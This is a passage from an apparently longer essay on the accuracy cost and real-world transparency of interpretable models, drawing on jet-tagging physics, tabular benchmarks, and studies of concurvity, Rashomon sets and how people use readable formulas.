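Another problem with the original comparison is that Li and Sun's two test sets had different sizes. The preprint doesn't state this, but readers can work it out from its tables. The difference matters because significance calculated from raw counts grows with the size of the test set. Doubling both the signal and the background raises the same classifier's significance by a factor of √2.

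A classifier is right about the signal it accepts and the background it rejects, so

accuracy × N = accepted signal + total background − accepted background

where N is the number of test jets. Total background is the same for every model tested on the same jets, so it cancels when one subtracts one model's equation from another's. With six features, subtracting the parallel LCF from the boosted trees gives

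(0.8754 − 0.6953) × N = (41,213 − 6,245) − (24,230 − 2,849) = 13,587

so N is about 75,400. The same calculation for three features gives about 83,300. A likely reason for the difference is that Li and Sun removed any jet with a value in the top or bottom 5% for any feature, and with fewer features they would have removed fewer jets.

Putting N back into the equation gives the total background, and from that the total signal. With six features there were about 44,400 signal and 31,100 background jets, and with three there were about 46,600 and 36,800. With these totals, one can convert the raw counts to efficiencies and divide signal efficiency by the square root of background efficiency, which gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the size of the test set.

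| Model | Signal efficiency | Background efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel LCF, three features | 73.6% | 11.2% | 2.20 |
| Perceptron, six features | 92.7% | 18.5% | 2.15 |
| Boosted trees, six features | 92.9% | 20.1% | 2.07 |
| Perceptron, three features | 91.1% | 20.5% | 2.01 |

After the adjustment, the pruned LCF leads the full perceptron by about 2%. The perceptron's ten runs in the later version vary by roughly that much, and the first version gives only one result per model. The two test sets also still contain somewhat different jets.

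The working points matter more. All the models were trained to classify accurately, and nobody adjusted their working points for significance. The perceptron accepts 93% of the signal, while the pruned LCF accepts 73.6%. A fair comparison would raise the perceptron's working point until it accepted the same share as LCF. If the perceptron's signal and background scores each follow a bell curve, with equal widths on some scale, it would then let through about 4% of the background, compared with LCF's 11%, and its ratio would be about 3.6. The bell curves are only an assumption, but the perceptron would have to rank the jets it accepts quite poorly for LCF to stay ahead.

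The black box was probably better, so Li and Sun were right to withdraw the claim. The claim was understandable, because the parallel LCF happens to operate at a strict working point and significance favors strict selection.

### Which readable model to compare

One dataset can't show how much less accurate readable models usually are. A broader comparison needs a strong readable model as well as a strong black box, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a readable model in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tested nine readable methods on 137 datasets where the answer is a number, and seven on 79 datasets with a yes-or-no answer. They count these as sixteen methods, although four appear in both lists. They tried up to 50 settings for each method on each dataset.

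EBMs, the additive models built from small trees, did best on both kinds of task. In regression tasks, where the answer is a number, the ranking was clear. EBMs were followed by a group that included symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) and IGANN (an additive neural network), and linear models were near the bottom.

On yes-or-no questions, EBMs had only a slight lead. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, was clearly the worst, and the other methods' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them consistently. They also tried to predict which method would do best from properties of the dataset, such as its size, the balance of its classes and how much the classes overlap. This worked for numerical answers but mostly failed for yes-or-no questions, so someone who needs a readable classifier has to try several.

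One method searches for a provably good small decision tree instead of building the tree greedily. Its trees were smaller than greedy ones and almost as accurate, but they took up to 100 times as long to train.

The study doesn't include any black-box models, so it can't show whether readability reduces accuracy. Its results do suggest that EBMs are a fair choice to represent readable models.

### The gap in percentage points

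Eisenberg and colleagues give the most direct figures. They tested TICL³ alongside EBMs, Neural Additive Models and several black boxes on four collections of classification datasets. The table shows average accuracy. TabICLv2 is the foundation model that TICL³ imitates.

| Collection | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Neural Additive Model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 82.7% | 76.4% |
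| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 78.0% |

The EBM's average accuracy, weighted by the number of datasets in each collection, is 1.1 percentage points below CatBoost's and 3.5 below TabICLv2's. At these rates, a lender using the EBM would make about 11 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than one using CatBoost, and 35 more than one using TabICLv2. On two of the four collections, the EBM and CatBoost have nearly the same accuracy.

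Logistic regression, a plain weighted sum, is 8.5 points below the foundation model TabICLv2. The EBM, whose curves a person can read, makes up about 5 of those points. Neural Additive Models are about a point less accurate than EBMs, perhaps because EBMs include pair terms by default.

Accuracy varies widely across datasets. On TALENT, its standard deviation is 18.6 points for the EBM and 16.6 for CatBoost. A minority of very poor results may therefore account for much of the EBM's two-point deficit in average accuracy there.

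Eisenberg and colleagues also limited every training set to 1,600 rows. Flexible models usually gain more from extra data, so the gap could be larger with larger training sets.

The gap is also wider when the model predicts a number instead of a class. On 119 regression datasets from TALENT, the EBM's typical error was 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's. An error in a classifier's score affects accuracy only if it moves a case across the decision threshold, whereas any error in a predicted number counts.

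### How often the readable model loses

An average gap of one point could mean a small loss on every dataset, or a large loss on a few and a tie on the rest. Rankings help distinguish these cases. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard that they keep up to date. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting others because, for example, they were duplicates, came from images, or weren't real prediction tasks.

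TabArena rates models with the Elo system from chess. The rating depends on how often a model beats each of the others, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to winning ten times out of eleven. In general, a model that is D points ahead should win a share

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of comparisons. An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the leaderboard from June 2026, lists the following ratings for the best version of each model. The last column comes from the formula.

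| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, a foundation model | 1,673 | 91% |
| RealMLP, a perceptron | 1,513 | 80% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,433 | 72% |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1,417 | 70% |
| EBM | 1,272 | – |
| Random forest | 1,171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 14% |

The ratings are uncertain by about 30 to 100 points, so either LightGBM or CatBoost could rank higher, but the EBM fairly clearly ranks below both. The EBM beats the random forest, also a black box, about 64% of the time.

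In Eisenberg and colleagues' figures, the EBM and CatBoost differ by only 0.1 points on datasets from the same benchmark. This is compatible with the Elo ratings, because Elo counts a narrow win the same as a win by ten points. If CatBoost is slightly better on most datasets, the EBM can have a clearly lower rating but almost the same average accuracy. The two tests also differ in that TabArena uses the full training data, tunes its models, and compares AUC instead of accuracy for yes-or-no questions.

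For the lender, the rating suggests that boosted trees would probably perform better, and the average suggests that the margin might be small.

### What tuning and ensembling do

Every model has settings that training doesn't learn, such as the depth of a tree. In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues try the default settings and 200 random alternatives for most models. They then either pick the best alternative or combine the predictions of several (ensembling).

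Ensembling changes the ranking considerably. In the first published results, the top three were TabM (a neural network), LightGBM and RealMLP, and CatBoost was fourth. Without ensembling, CatBoost would have beaten all three. When researchers choose settings using a single held-out sample instead of cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the data, they underestimate every model and favour those that already contain an ensemble.

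Ensembling affects the readability of some models more than others. A single decision tree or rule list stops being readable once ten or twenty others vote alongside it, as happened with the forests that Yang and colleagues had to use. If the lender averages the scores of five additive models, however, the result is another additive model, and each of its curves is the average of five curves. Its list of pair terms may be longer, because the five models can contain different pairs. If the lender averages the five predicted probabilities instead, the result is generally not additive, because the logistic function is nonlinear and is applied to each total before the averaging.

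The EBM rating of 1,272 is for a tuned and ensembled version. A single EBM with curves that fit on a few pages could well rate lower. The EBM also took longer to tune. According to Codesota, the full search took about 2,930 seconds per 1,000 rows for the EBM and 417 for LightGBM.

Poor settings can also make a readable model look worse than it is, or make a new one look better by comparison. In the study that introduced IGANN, an additive network, IGANN beat EBMs on small datasets. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs did better overall, and they think the earlier result came from setting the EBM's number of pair terms to zero. Poor settings probably also explain why the Neural Additive Model did far worse than logistic regression in SparXnet's heart disease test.

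Comparisons by people introducing a new readable model deserve some suspicion, whatever the result, because those people have an interest in the outcome. Independent benchmarks are better, but their authors have interests too. Several TabArena authors also develop models on its leaderboard, including RealMLP, TabICL and an earlier TabPFN, as they state in the paper.

### The strongest opponents

Until recently, boosted trees were the strongest black-box models on tabular data. On the June 2026 leaderboard, the four best single models are all foundation models. TabPFN-3 reached its rating of 1,673 with default settings and about five seconds of computing per 1,000 rows. It ran on a graphics processor, however, while the EBM and LightGBM ran on ordinary processors. TabPFN-3 was only 22 points behind AutoGluon, an automatic system that takes four hours to combine many models.

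Other tests have had similar results. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, by mindfulmodeler, describes a benchmark of 189 classification tasks on which the current generation of foundation models wins about 83% of the time on accuracy. The consultancy AIMultiple has tested still newer models, including TabPFN-3.5 and LimiX-2. On medium-sized tables that mix numbers and categories, LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 85.5%, against 83.4% for CatBoost. On large numerical tables, the best foundation models averaged 99.6% and XGBoost 97.0%, which means that XGBoost puts 30 of every 1,000 pairs of cases in the wrong order and the foundation models put 4.

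Foundation models weaken one of the better arguments for readable models. A simple model has fewer ways to fit random noise, so with a few hundred cases it could often match a black box that needed thousands. A foundation model has already learned from a huge number of other tables, so it needs much less new data. Foundation models now have a strong lead on TabArena's small datasets, where TabPFN-3 is 253 points ahead of LightGBM, which corresponds to winning 81% of comparisons.

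Simple models still do fairly well on small numerical tables. On tables with at most 1,000 rows and only numerical features, AIMultiple found an average AUC of 93.7% for LimiX-2 and 91.2% for logistic regression. When the tables also contained categorical features, logistic regression's average fell to 77.5%.

The version of the foundation model TabPFN in the first TabArena results could handle at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, and Erickson and colleagues tested it only on datasets within those limits. Later versions accept larger tables. A foundation model can also help build a readable model, as in TICL³, which was only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average, although part of it remains opaque.

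### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

Rudin and others deny that interpretability reduces accuracy, at least for data with meaningful features. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) offer some of the best evidence for this view in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They trained 68,500 models to compare seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

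This is a fairly modest claim, because a strict trade-off would mean that a more readable model is always less accurate, and a handful of counterexamples is enough to disprove that. TabArena's ratings imply plenty of them, since the EBM should beat LightGBM on about 28 of every 100 datasets, though it should lose on the other 72. The study by Kruschel and colleagues also came before the foundation models that now lead the rankings, which should beat the EBM about nine times out of ten.

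*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. How close that makes them depends on what "predictive power" means. Suppose it means the improvement over always predicting the more common class. If always predicting that class is wrong 30% of the time and the best black box is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the improvement is wrong 12% of the time, which is a fifth more mistakes than the black box makes.

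The same way of counting helps explain why the gap nearly disappears on some datasets. Suppose 60% of cases belong to the more common class, and the features are too uninformative for any model to exceed 70% accuracy. A readable model with 90% of the possible improvement then reaches 69%, a gap of one point. If the features determine the answer completely, the best model reaches 100% and the readable one 96%, a gap of four points. Soegeng and colleagues' rules matched the black box on reoffending, which looks like the first kind of problem. They fell well behind on jungle chess, which is more like the second because the board position and the rules of the game leave little to chance.

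Many of the high-stakes decisions that worry Rudin, such as bail and lending, involve predicting what people will do from a few facts about them. These problems are noisy, so a small accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models is plausible. This reasoning doesn't apply to every tabular dataset, or to jets, where the features contain much more information and the remaining errors matter.

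Theory only partly settles which kind of model is more accurate. A large enough network can closely reproduce any additive model's curves, so with unlimited data and perfect training it should be practically as accurate or better. But real training sets are finite, and a restriction that matches the data can help. If each feature acts separately, an additive model starts with the right structure, while a more flexible model has to learn it. A readable model can therefore be more accurate, but the advantage comes from how well its restrictions fit the data rather than from its readability.

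In the benchmarks, readable classifiers usually lose some accuracy to black-box models, so "no trade-off" is wrong as a general forecast, though it is a fair warning against assuming a loss in every case. On a typical classification table, a good additive model is about one percentage point less accurate than boosted trees and three or four points less accurate than a foundation model. Cuts, single trees and short rule lists usually lose more. The loss on a particular dataset can range from zero to more than ten points. Billa and colleagues couldn't predict even which readable classifier would do best, so the only reliable way to find the loss is to train both kinds of model.

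The benchmarks do not test Rudin's strongest argument, that people who can read a model can find and correct faults in its data, as they did in the electrical-grid project. TabArena gives every model the same fixed columns, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could raise accuracy and change the ranking.

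## Where transparency is lost on real data

Benchmarks measure how much accuracy a lender gives up by choosing a readable model, but not how much the lender learns by reading it. For example, an additive model's curves show exactly how it computes its predictions, but they can mislead the lender about how debt affects repayment if two features record the same debt.

### Two copies of one feature

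Suppose the lender has two figures for each applicant's debt, the stated debt from the application form and the recorded debt from bank records, and they rarely differ by more than a percentage point. Model A subtracts 0.05 points for each percentage point of stated debt and does not use recorded debt. Model B subtracts 0.025 points for each percentage point of stated debt and the same for recorded debt. Model C adds 0.05 points for each percentage point of stated debt and subtracts 0.10 for each percentage point of recorded debt.

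| Stated debt | Recorded debt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 42% | 42% | −2.10 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| 42% | 43% | −2.10 | −2.13 | −2.20 |
| 55% | 54% | −2.75 | −2.73 | −2.65 |

The three models never differ by more than 0.1 points here, so their predicted chances of repayment differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. Yet a reader of model A would conclude that the bank's figure is irrelevant, and a reader of model C would conclude that stating a higher debt helps. The models fit the training data almost equally well, so the random starting point may determine which one training produces.

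The same thing can happen with any shape of curve. The lender can add a function to the curve for stated debt and subtract the same function from the curve for recorded debt, and the scores hardly change. If the function is a step, this moves a threshold from one curve to the other, so the 1.5-point drop at 40% could appear on either curve, or half of it on each. Centring every curve at zero stops constants from moving between curves but doesn't prevent this.

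The models do give different scores to applicants whose two figures diverge. Someone who states 30% when the bank's figure is 42% gets −1.5 points from model A and −2.7 from model C. The training data contain few such applicants and so provide little evidence about how to score them, although a lender would probably want to look at them most closely.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It arises when the curves for some features can together reproduce the curve for another, even if the features aren't near-copies of each other. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in a small sample, a flexible enough network can reproduce a curve just by interpolating. If 200 applicants all have different debt figures, a network that can fit any 200 values can convert each applicant's debt into the points they get for account age, even if debt and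 account age are unrelated.

Copied features affect LCF differently. One of Li and Sun's synthetic datasets has one useful feature and two noisy, rescaled copies of it. The sequential strategy cut the original feature, and its later cuts kept almost the full range of the copies. Its accuracy was 84.0%, about the best that one such feature allows. The strategy would presumably have cut a copy instead if Li and Sun had listed it first, so these cuts could mislead a reader into thinking that the copies hardly matter. The parallel strategy cut all three features, which rejected more of the signal and lowered accuracy to 80.4%.

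### Penalising correlated curves

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, add a term to the loss of an additive network:

loss = prediction error + λ × (average correlation between two curves, ignoring sign)

The average covers every pair of features, and each correlation is between the points that two curves give to the same cases. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two debt curves rise and fall together in model B and move in opposite directions in model C, so both models get a high penalty. Model A gets none because one of its curves is flat. The penalty therefore favours model A, or its mirror image, which uses only the bank's figure. Siems and colleagues prove that if no two curves are correlated, concurvity is impossible.

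One test of the penalty used data in which the outcome equalled one feature and a second feature was irrelevant. When the features were independent, the networks learned the right curves with or without the penalty. When the features were identical, unpenalised networks used both, while penalised networks used one or the other about equally often. At a correlation of 0.9, penalised networks used the right feature more often than the wrong one.

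Siems and colleagues tested the penalty on real data by training 60 networks with it and 60 without it on Californian house prices. Without it, the importance of correlated features varied a lot from one network to the next, and the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. With it, both features contributed little. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, barely changed. The penalty raised the typical test error from about 0.58 to 0.64, or 10%. By comparison, adding pair terms lowered an EBM's error on house prices by 16% in Koike's tests.

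Much of the lost accuracy may come from how the networks used location. Latitude and longitude are strongly correlated in California because the state runs diagonally, but a model needs both to distinguish San Francisco from the desert. The penalty pushed the networks towards relying on one of the two. The importance of each coordinate then fell into two clusters, with longitude, for example, mattering a lot in some networks and little in others. Each display became simpler, but which display a reader saw still depended on the network's starting point.

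Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, object that this choice is arbitrary and that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. In their test with two features correlated at 0.9, a stronger penalty lowered the correlation between the curves but left a nonlinear dependence. They suggest penalising every kind of dependence, but with strongly dependent features such a penalty would probably have to flatten one of the curves, and the choice of which one would again need to be justified.

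In another example, no penalty could pick the right features from accuracy alone. The outcome depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6, and feature 5 is roughly the square of feature 3. An additive network given features 1, 5 and 6 had an error of 0.528. Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between random starts. Feature 3 helps to produce feature 5, so a display that credits feature 3 isn't entirely wrong, but it doesn't show that feature 5 acts directly on the outcome.

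A lender can at least check for the problem. On the Adult income data, Siems and colleagues found that the curves were almost uncorrelated even without the penalty.

### Many models fit equally well

Correlation is only one reason different models can fit the same data. This is called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. For small decision trees, *REALITrees* (2026) measures the loss as the error plus a penalty for each leaf. If the best tree has a loss of 0.200 and the margin is 5%, the set contains every tree with a loss up to 0.210.

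Even a single threshold can have many equally good values. If nobody in the training data has debt between 38% and 42%, every threshold in that range makes the same decisions on those data, but an applicant with 41% gets the loan under only some of them. More data usually narrow the range. Li and Sun trained LCF ten times on each synthetic dataset, with 100,000 training cases. The thresholds on informative features barely changed between runs, while those on useless features ended up almost anywhere. The ten runs apparently shared the same training data, so they don't show how much the thresholds would change with a new sample.

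The order of the input features can also change the thresholds and importance scores that a model shows. Li and Sun put the same seven features into LCF in two orders. Under the sequential strategy, one weak feature had zero importance in the first order, and its cut removed nothing. In the second order, it came before a stronger feature, its cut did remove something, and its importance was above zero. Accuracy was 88.3% in one case and 88.4% in the other.

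Additive models can give conflicting results on much more sensitive questions. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training them on the Broward County reoffending data. One was a variant of the EBM that trains each new tree on the most useful feature instead of cycling through all of them. Its AUC was 74.5% and its curve for race was almost flat. A model with smooth curves had an AUC of 74.3% and showed a strong effect of race. A third method, which favours flat curves with few jumps, reached 74.2% and showed no effect of time spent in jail, while the smooth model's predicted risk rose steeply with it. The AUCs varied by about 1.5 points between repeated runs, so these differences in accuracy are no reason to trust one model's curves over another's.

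Chang and colleagues think the flat curve for race is the more dangerous display, because correlated features may carry the effect instead. When they removed race from an ordinary EBM, its overall loss rose by only 0.1%. This complicates Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion of deleting the curve for race after training, because deletion removes only the effect that training assigned to that curve, and this can differ greatly between two equally accurate models.

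The training method also affects which thresholds appear. In data on deaths in intensive care, an EBM's risk curve dips near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. But when they replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Doctors may still treat patients this way, but the dips at those two values are weaker evidence of it than they seem. Smooth curves have the opposite fault of blurring jumps that are in the data.

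Several recent papers try to describe the whole set of good models instead of picking one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) drew 100 additive models for the intensive-care data, all with a loss within 1% of the best. Many of their curves followed similar trends, though some varied. For decision trees, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present an algorithm that regularly finds almost the entire set with far less time and memory than earlier methods.

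The number of trees in such a set can exaggerate the disagreement. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that many of the trees may differ in form but make identical predictions. A tree that checks debt and then late payments can give the same results as one that checks them in the reverse order. Additive models can also agree, as when Di Cecco compared different ways of fitting them to the same data and the methods that converged agreed on the curves.

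When similarly accurate models rely on different features, whoever picks the model also picks the explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this explanation hackability. It proposes finding, for each feature, the share of near-optimal models in which it is important, and then taking the highest share. If even the highest share is low, a lender could choose which features to report without losing accuracy. This can also happen unintentionally. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes models of gene activity in which the range of settings that researchers try determines which genes they report.

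*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a finding by Pawelczyk and colleagues that advice based on one model's decision boundary can be invalid for another, equally good model. A rejected applicant who lowers debt to 40% to meet the displayed limit could be rejected again if the lender has since retrained the model and the new limit is 38%.

Researchers usually recommend reporting a feature's importance as a range across the good models, or showing experts several models, as Zhang and colleagues prefer. Even the full range can mislead if an important feature is missing from the data. For example, if the lender doesn't record job losses, every good model may exaggerate the effect of late payments. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) addresses this problem.

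### Rules applied before the model

People make some of a classifier's design decisions before training, and the display may not show them. One example is LCF's hand-set centre for each feature. For jet mass, Li and Sun chose 80 GeV, about the mass of the W boson, so LCF started with a very useful fact about the signal. They write that the choice isn't strict, but that a badly placed centre can turn a two-sided cut into a one-sided one and make the model less accurate.

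Transparency is also lost through a filter that dropped jets in the top or bottom 5% for any feature. Li and Sun used it to limit outliers and keep training stable, since many background jets have very low values on five of the features. The filter in effect adds a lower and an upper cut on each feature, twelve in all, and none of them appears among the learned cuts.

Li and Sun don't report how many jets the filter removed. The paper describes a test set of 50,000 signal and 50,000 background jets, but applying the calculation used to size the preprint's test sets to the published results gives only about 44,500 signal and 31,200 background jets. The filter therefore seems to have removed 11% of the signal and 38% of the background before any of the displayed cuts were applied.

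This inference relies on rounded figures and assumes that the test set had its stated size before filtering. However, the published significance of 6.48 supports it, because the boosted trees' counts give 6.50 with the inferred totals and 7.32 with the stated totals.

A filter that keeps 89% of the signal and 62% of the background raises significance by about 13%, more than the 10% gap between LCF's sequential cuts and the perceptron. The published figures don't include this gain because they measure efficiency only among jets that survived the filter. But a physicist who applied the six displayed cuts to unfiltered jets would get different efficiencies, which the published results don't report.

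Filling in missing values can create a threshold. The intensive-care data include a measure of how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood. Hospitals usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data replaced the missing values with the average, 332. Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's curve drops sharply at exactly that value because many low-risk patients share it. The curve reflects the data correctly, but a doctor could mistake the drop for an effect of lung function. A separate yes-or-no feature for "not measured" would have shown the reader that the drop came from the missing measurements.

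### A threshold on a pixel

LCF's cuts on jets are readable largely because physicists had already designed the six features. Four of these features combine particle energies with the angles between particles. A physicist who knows why W bosons tend to produce high or low values of such a feature can interpret a cut on it.

Baldi, Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Jet Substructure Classification in High-Energy Physics with Deep Neural Networks*, created the simulated jets that Li and Sun later used. They trained boosted trees on the same six features and a deep network on 32-by-32-pixel images of the jets. Each pixel held the energy deposited in one small area of the detector. Both methods trained on about 10 million jets. Some tests added an average of 50 unrelated collisions to each event, as happens at a busy collider.

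| | Boosted trees, six features | Deep network, images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| AUC, with extra collisions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Signal efficiency at 10% background | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| Signal efficiency at 10% background, with extra collisions | 81.5% | 84.3% |

Six numbers therefore contained nearly all of the useful information in 1,024 pixels. The images helped more in the realistic case with extra collisions, and Baldi and colleagues suggest this is because physicists designed the features for idealised jets. Li and Sun's comparison can't be used to measure the information lost by replacing images with features, because they gave the perceptron and the boosted trees the same six features as LCF.

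Someone could train cuts on the pixels directly, but they would be almost useless to a reader. When a W boson's energy ends up in two narrow deposits, the jet's mass is roughly

mass = angle between the deposits × √(energy of one × energy of the other)

Deposits of 150 and 200 GeV give the W boson's mass of 80 GeV if they are 0.46 radians apart, or about five pixels. Deposits of 50 and 300 GeV give the same mass if they are 0.65 radians apart, or about seven pixels. The two jets light up different pixels with different energies, so no threshold on a single pixel corresponds to a mass of 80 GeV. An additive model with a curve for every pixel couldn't express the product of two energies either.

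Each pixel represents a position relative to the jet's own axis, not a fixed place in the detector. Baldi and colleagues centred each image on the jet's energy, rotated it so that its main axis pointed in a standard direction, and flipped it if necessary to put the brightest pixel in the top half. "More than 5 GeV in pixel 400" can therefore refer to different parts of the detector for different jets.

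Many newer networks take as input a list of the particles in a jet. According to *Assessing Parameter Redundancy in Transformers for Jet Tagging* (2026), the length of the list varies from jet to jet and its order has no physical meaning. A threshold on the seventh particle's energy would therefore mean nothing unless someone first sorted the particles, for example by momentum. The paper also says that designed features have clear physical meanings but use only part of the measured information.

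*Patch Hierarchical Attention Transformer for Efficient Particle Jet Tagging* (2026) lists three large particle-based networks that recognise jets from top quarks with an accuracy of 94.0% to 94.2% and an AUC of about 0.987. These figures can't be compared with Baldi and colleagues' results, which are for W bosons, because W bosons and top quarks produce different jets.

Classifiers may have less room to improve on W bosons. In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) estimated the limit on performance by generating synthetic jets from a model whose probabilities they could calculate, which let them work out the best possible classifier for those jets. Current networks fell short of that limit by much less for W bosons than for top quarks.

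Baldi and colleagues still want to keep the designed features, because physicists can use quantities they understand to check where a simulation goes wrong.

### What people do with a clear model

Even a faithful display of meaningful features helps only if people use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a simple model:

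price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw this formula, while others saw only its predictions. Two other groups got an eight-feature version, one with the formula and one without. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

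In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predictions far too high. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of about $1.5 million, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms.

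People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because their own estimates were less accurate than the model's.

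Surprisingly, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistaken price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw a black box did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why.

| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes, on one of two unusual apartments (p = 0.003) |
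| 2 | 750 | Prices lowered to typical American levels | Yes, on one of two (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Without the warning, yes, on both (p < 0.001); with it, no significant difference |

Their explanation is that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because the formula stopped doing harm once a message pointed out the unusual number. But the result is better evidence that people missed the problem than that overload was the reason, since the message would also have helped someone who trusted the formula and stopped thinking about the apartment.

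A lender could address the harm with little effort by asking loan officers to write down their own judgment before they see the model's, or by flagging applicants who are unlike most of the training data. It is unknown whether the harm would occur with a list of cuts or a set of curves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only weighted sums, on members of the public, and they suggest testing decision trees, rule lists and expert users in future experiments.

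A later experiment, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), asked people to judge which black-box model was more accurate from lists of feature weights. It found no evidence that the number of features listed affected their success (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). A short list may therefore help people predict a model's output without helping them judge its accuracy.

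Transparency did help the experimenters themselves in the apartment study. They could see from the formula that the model would add $350,000 for every extra bathroom, however small the apartment, and they used this to construct cases where it would fail. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box.
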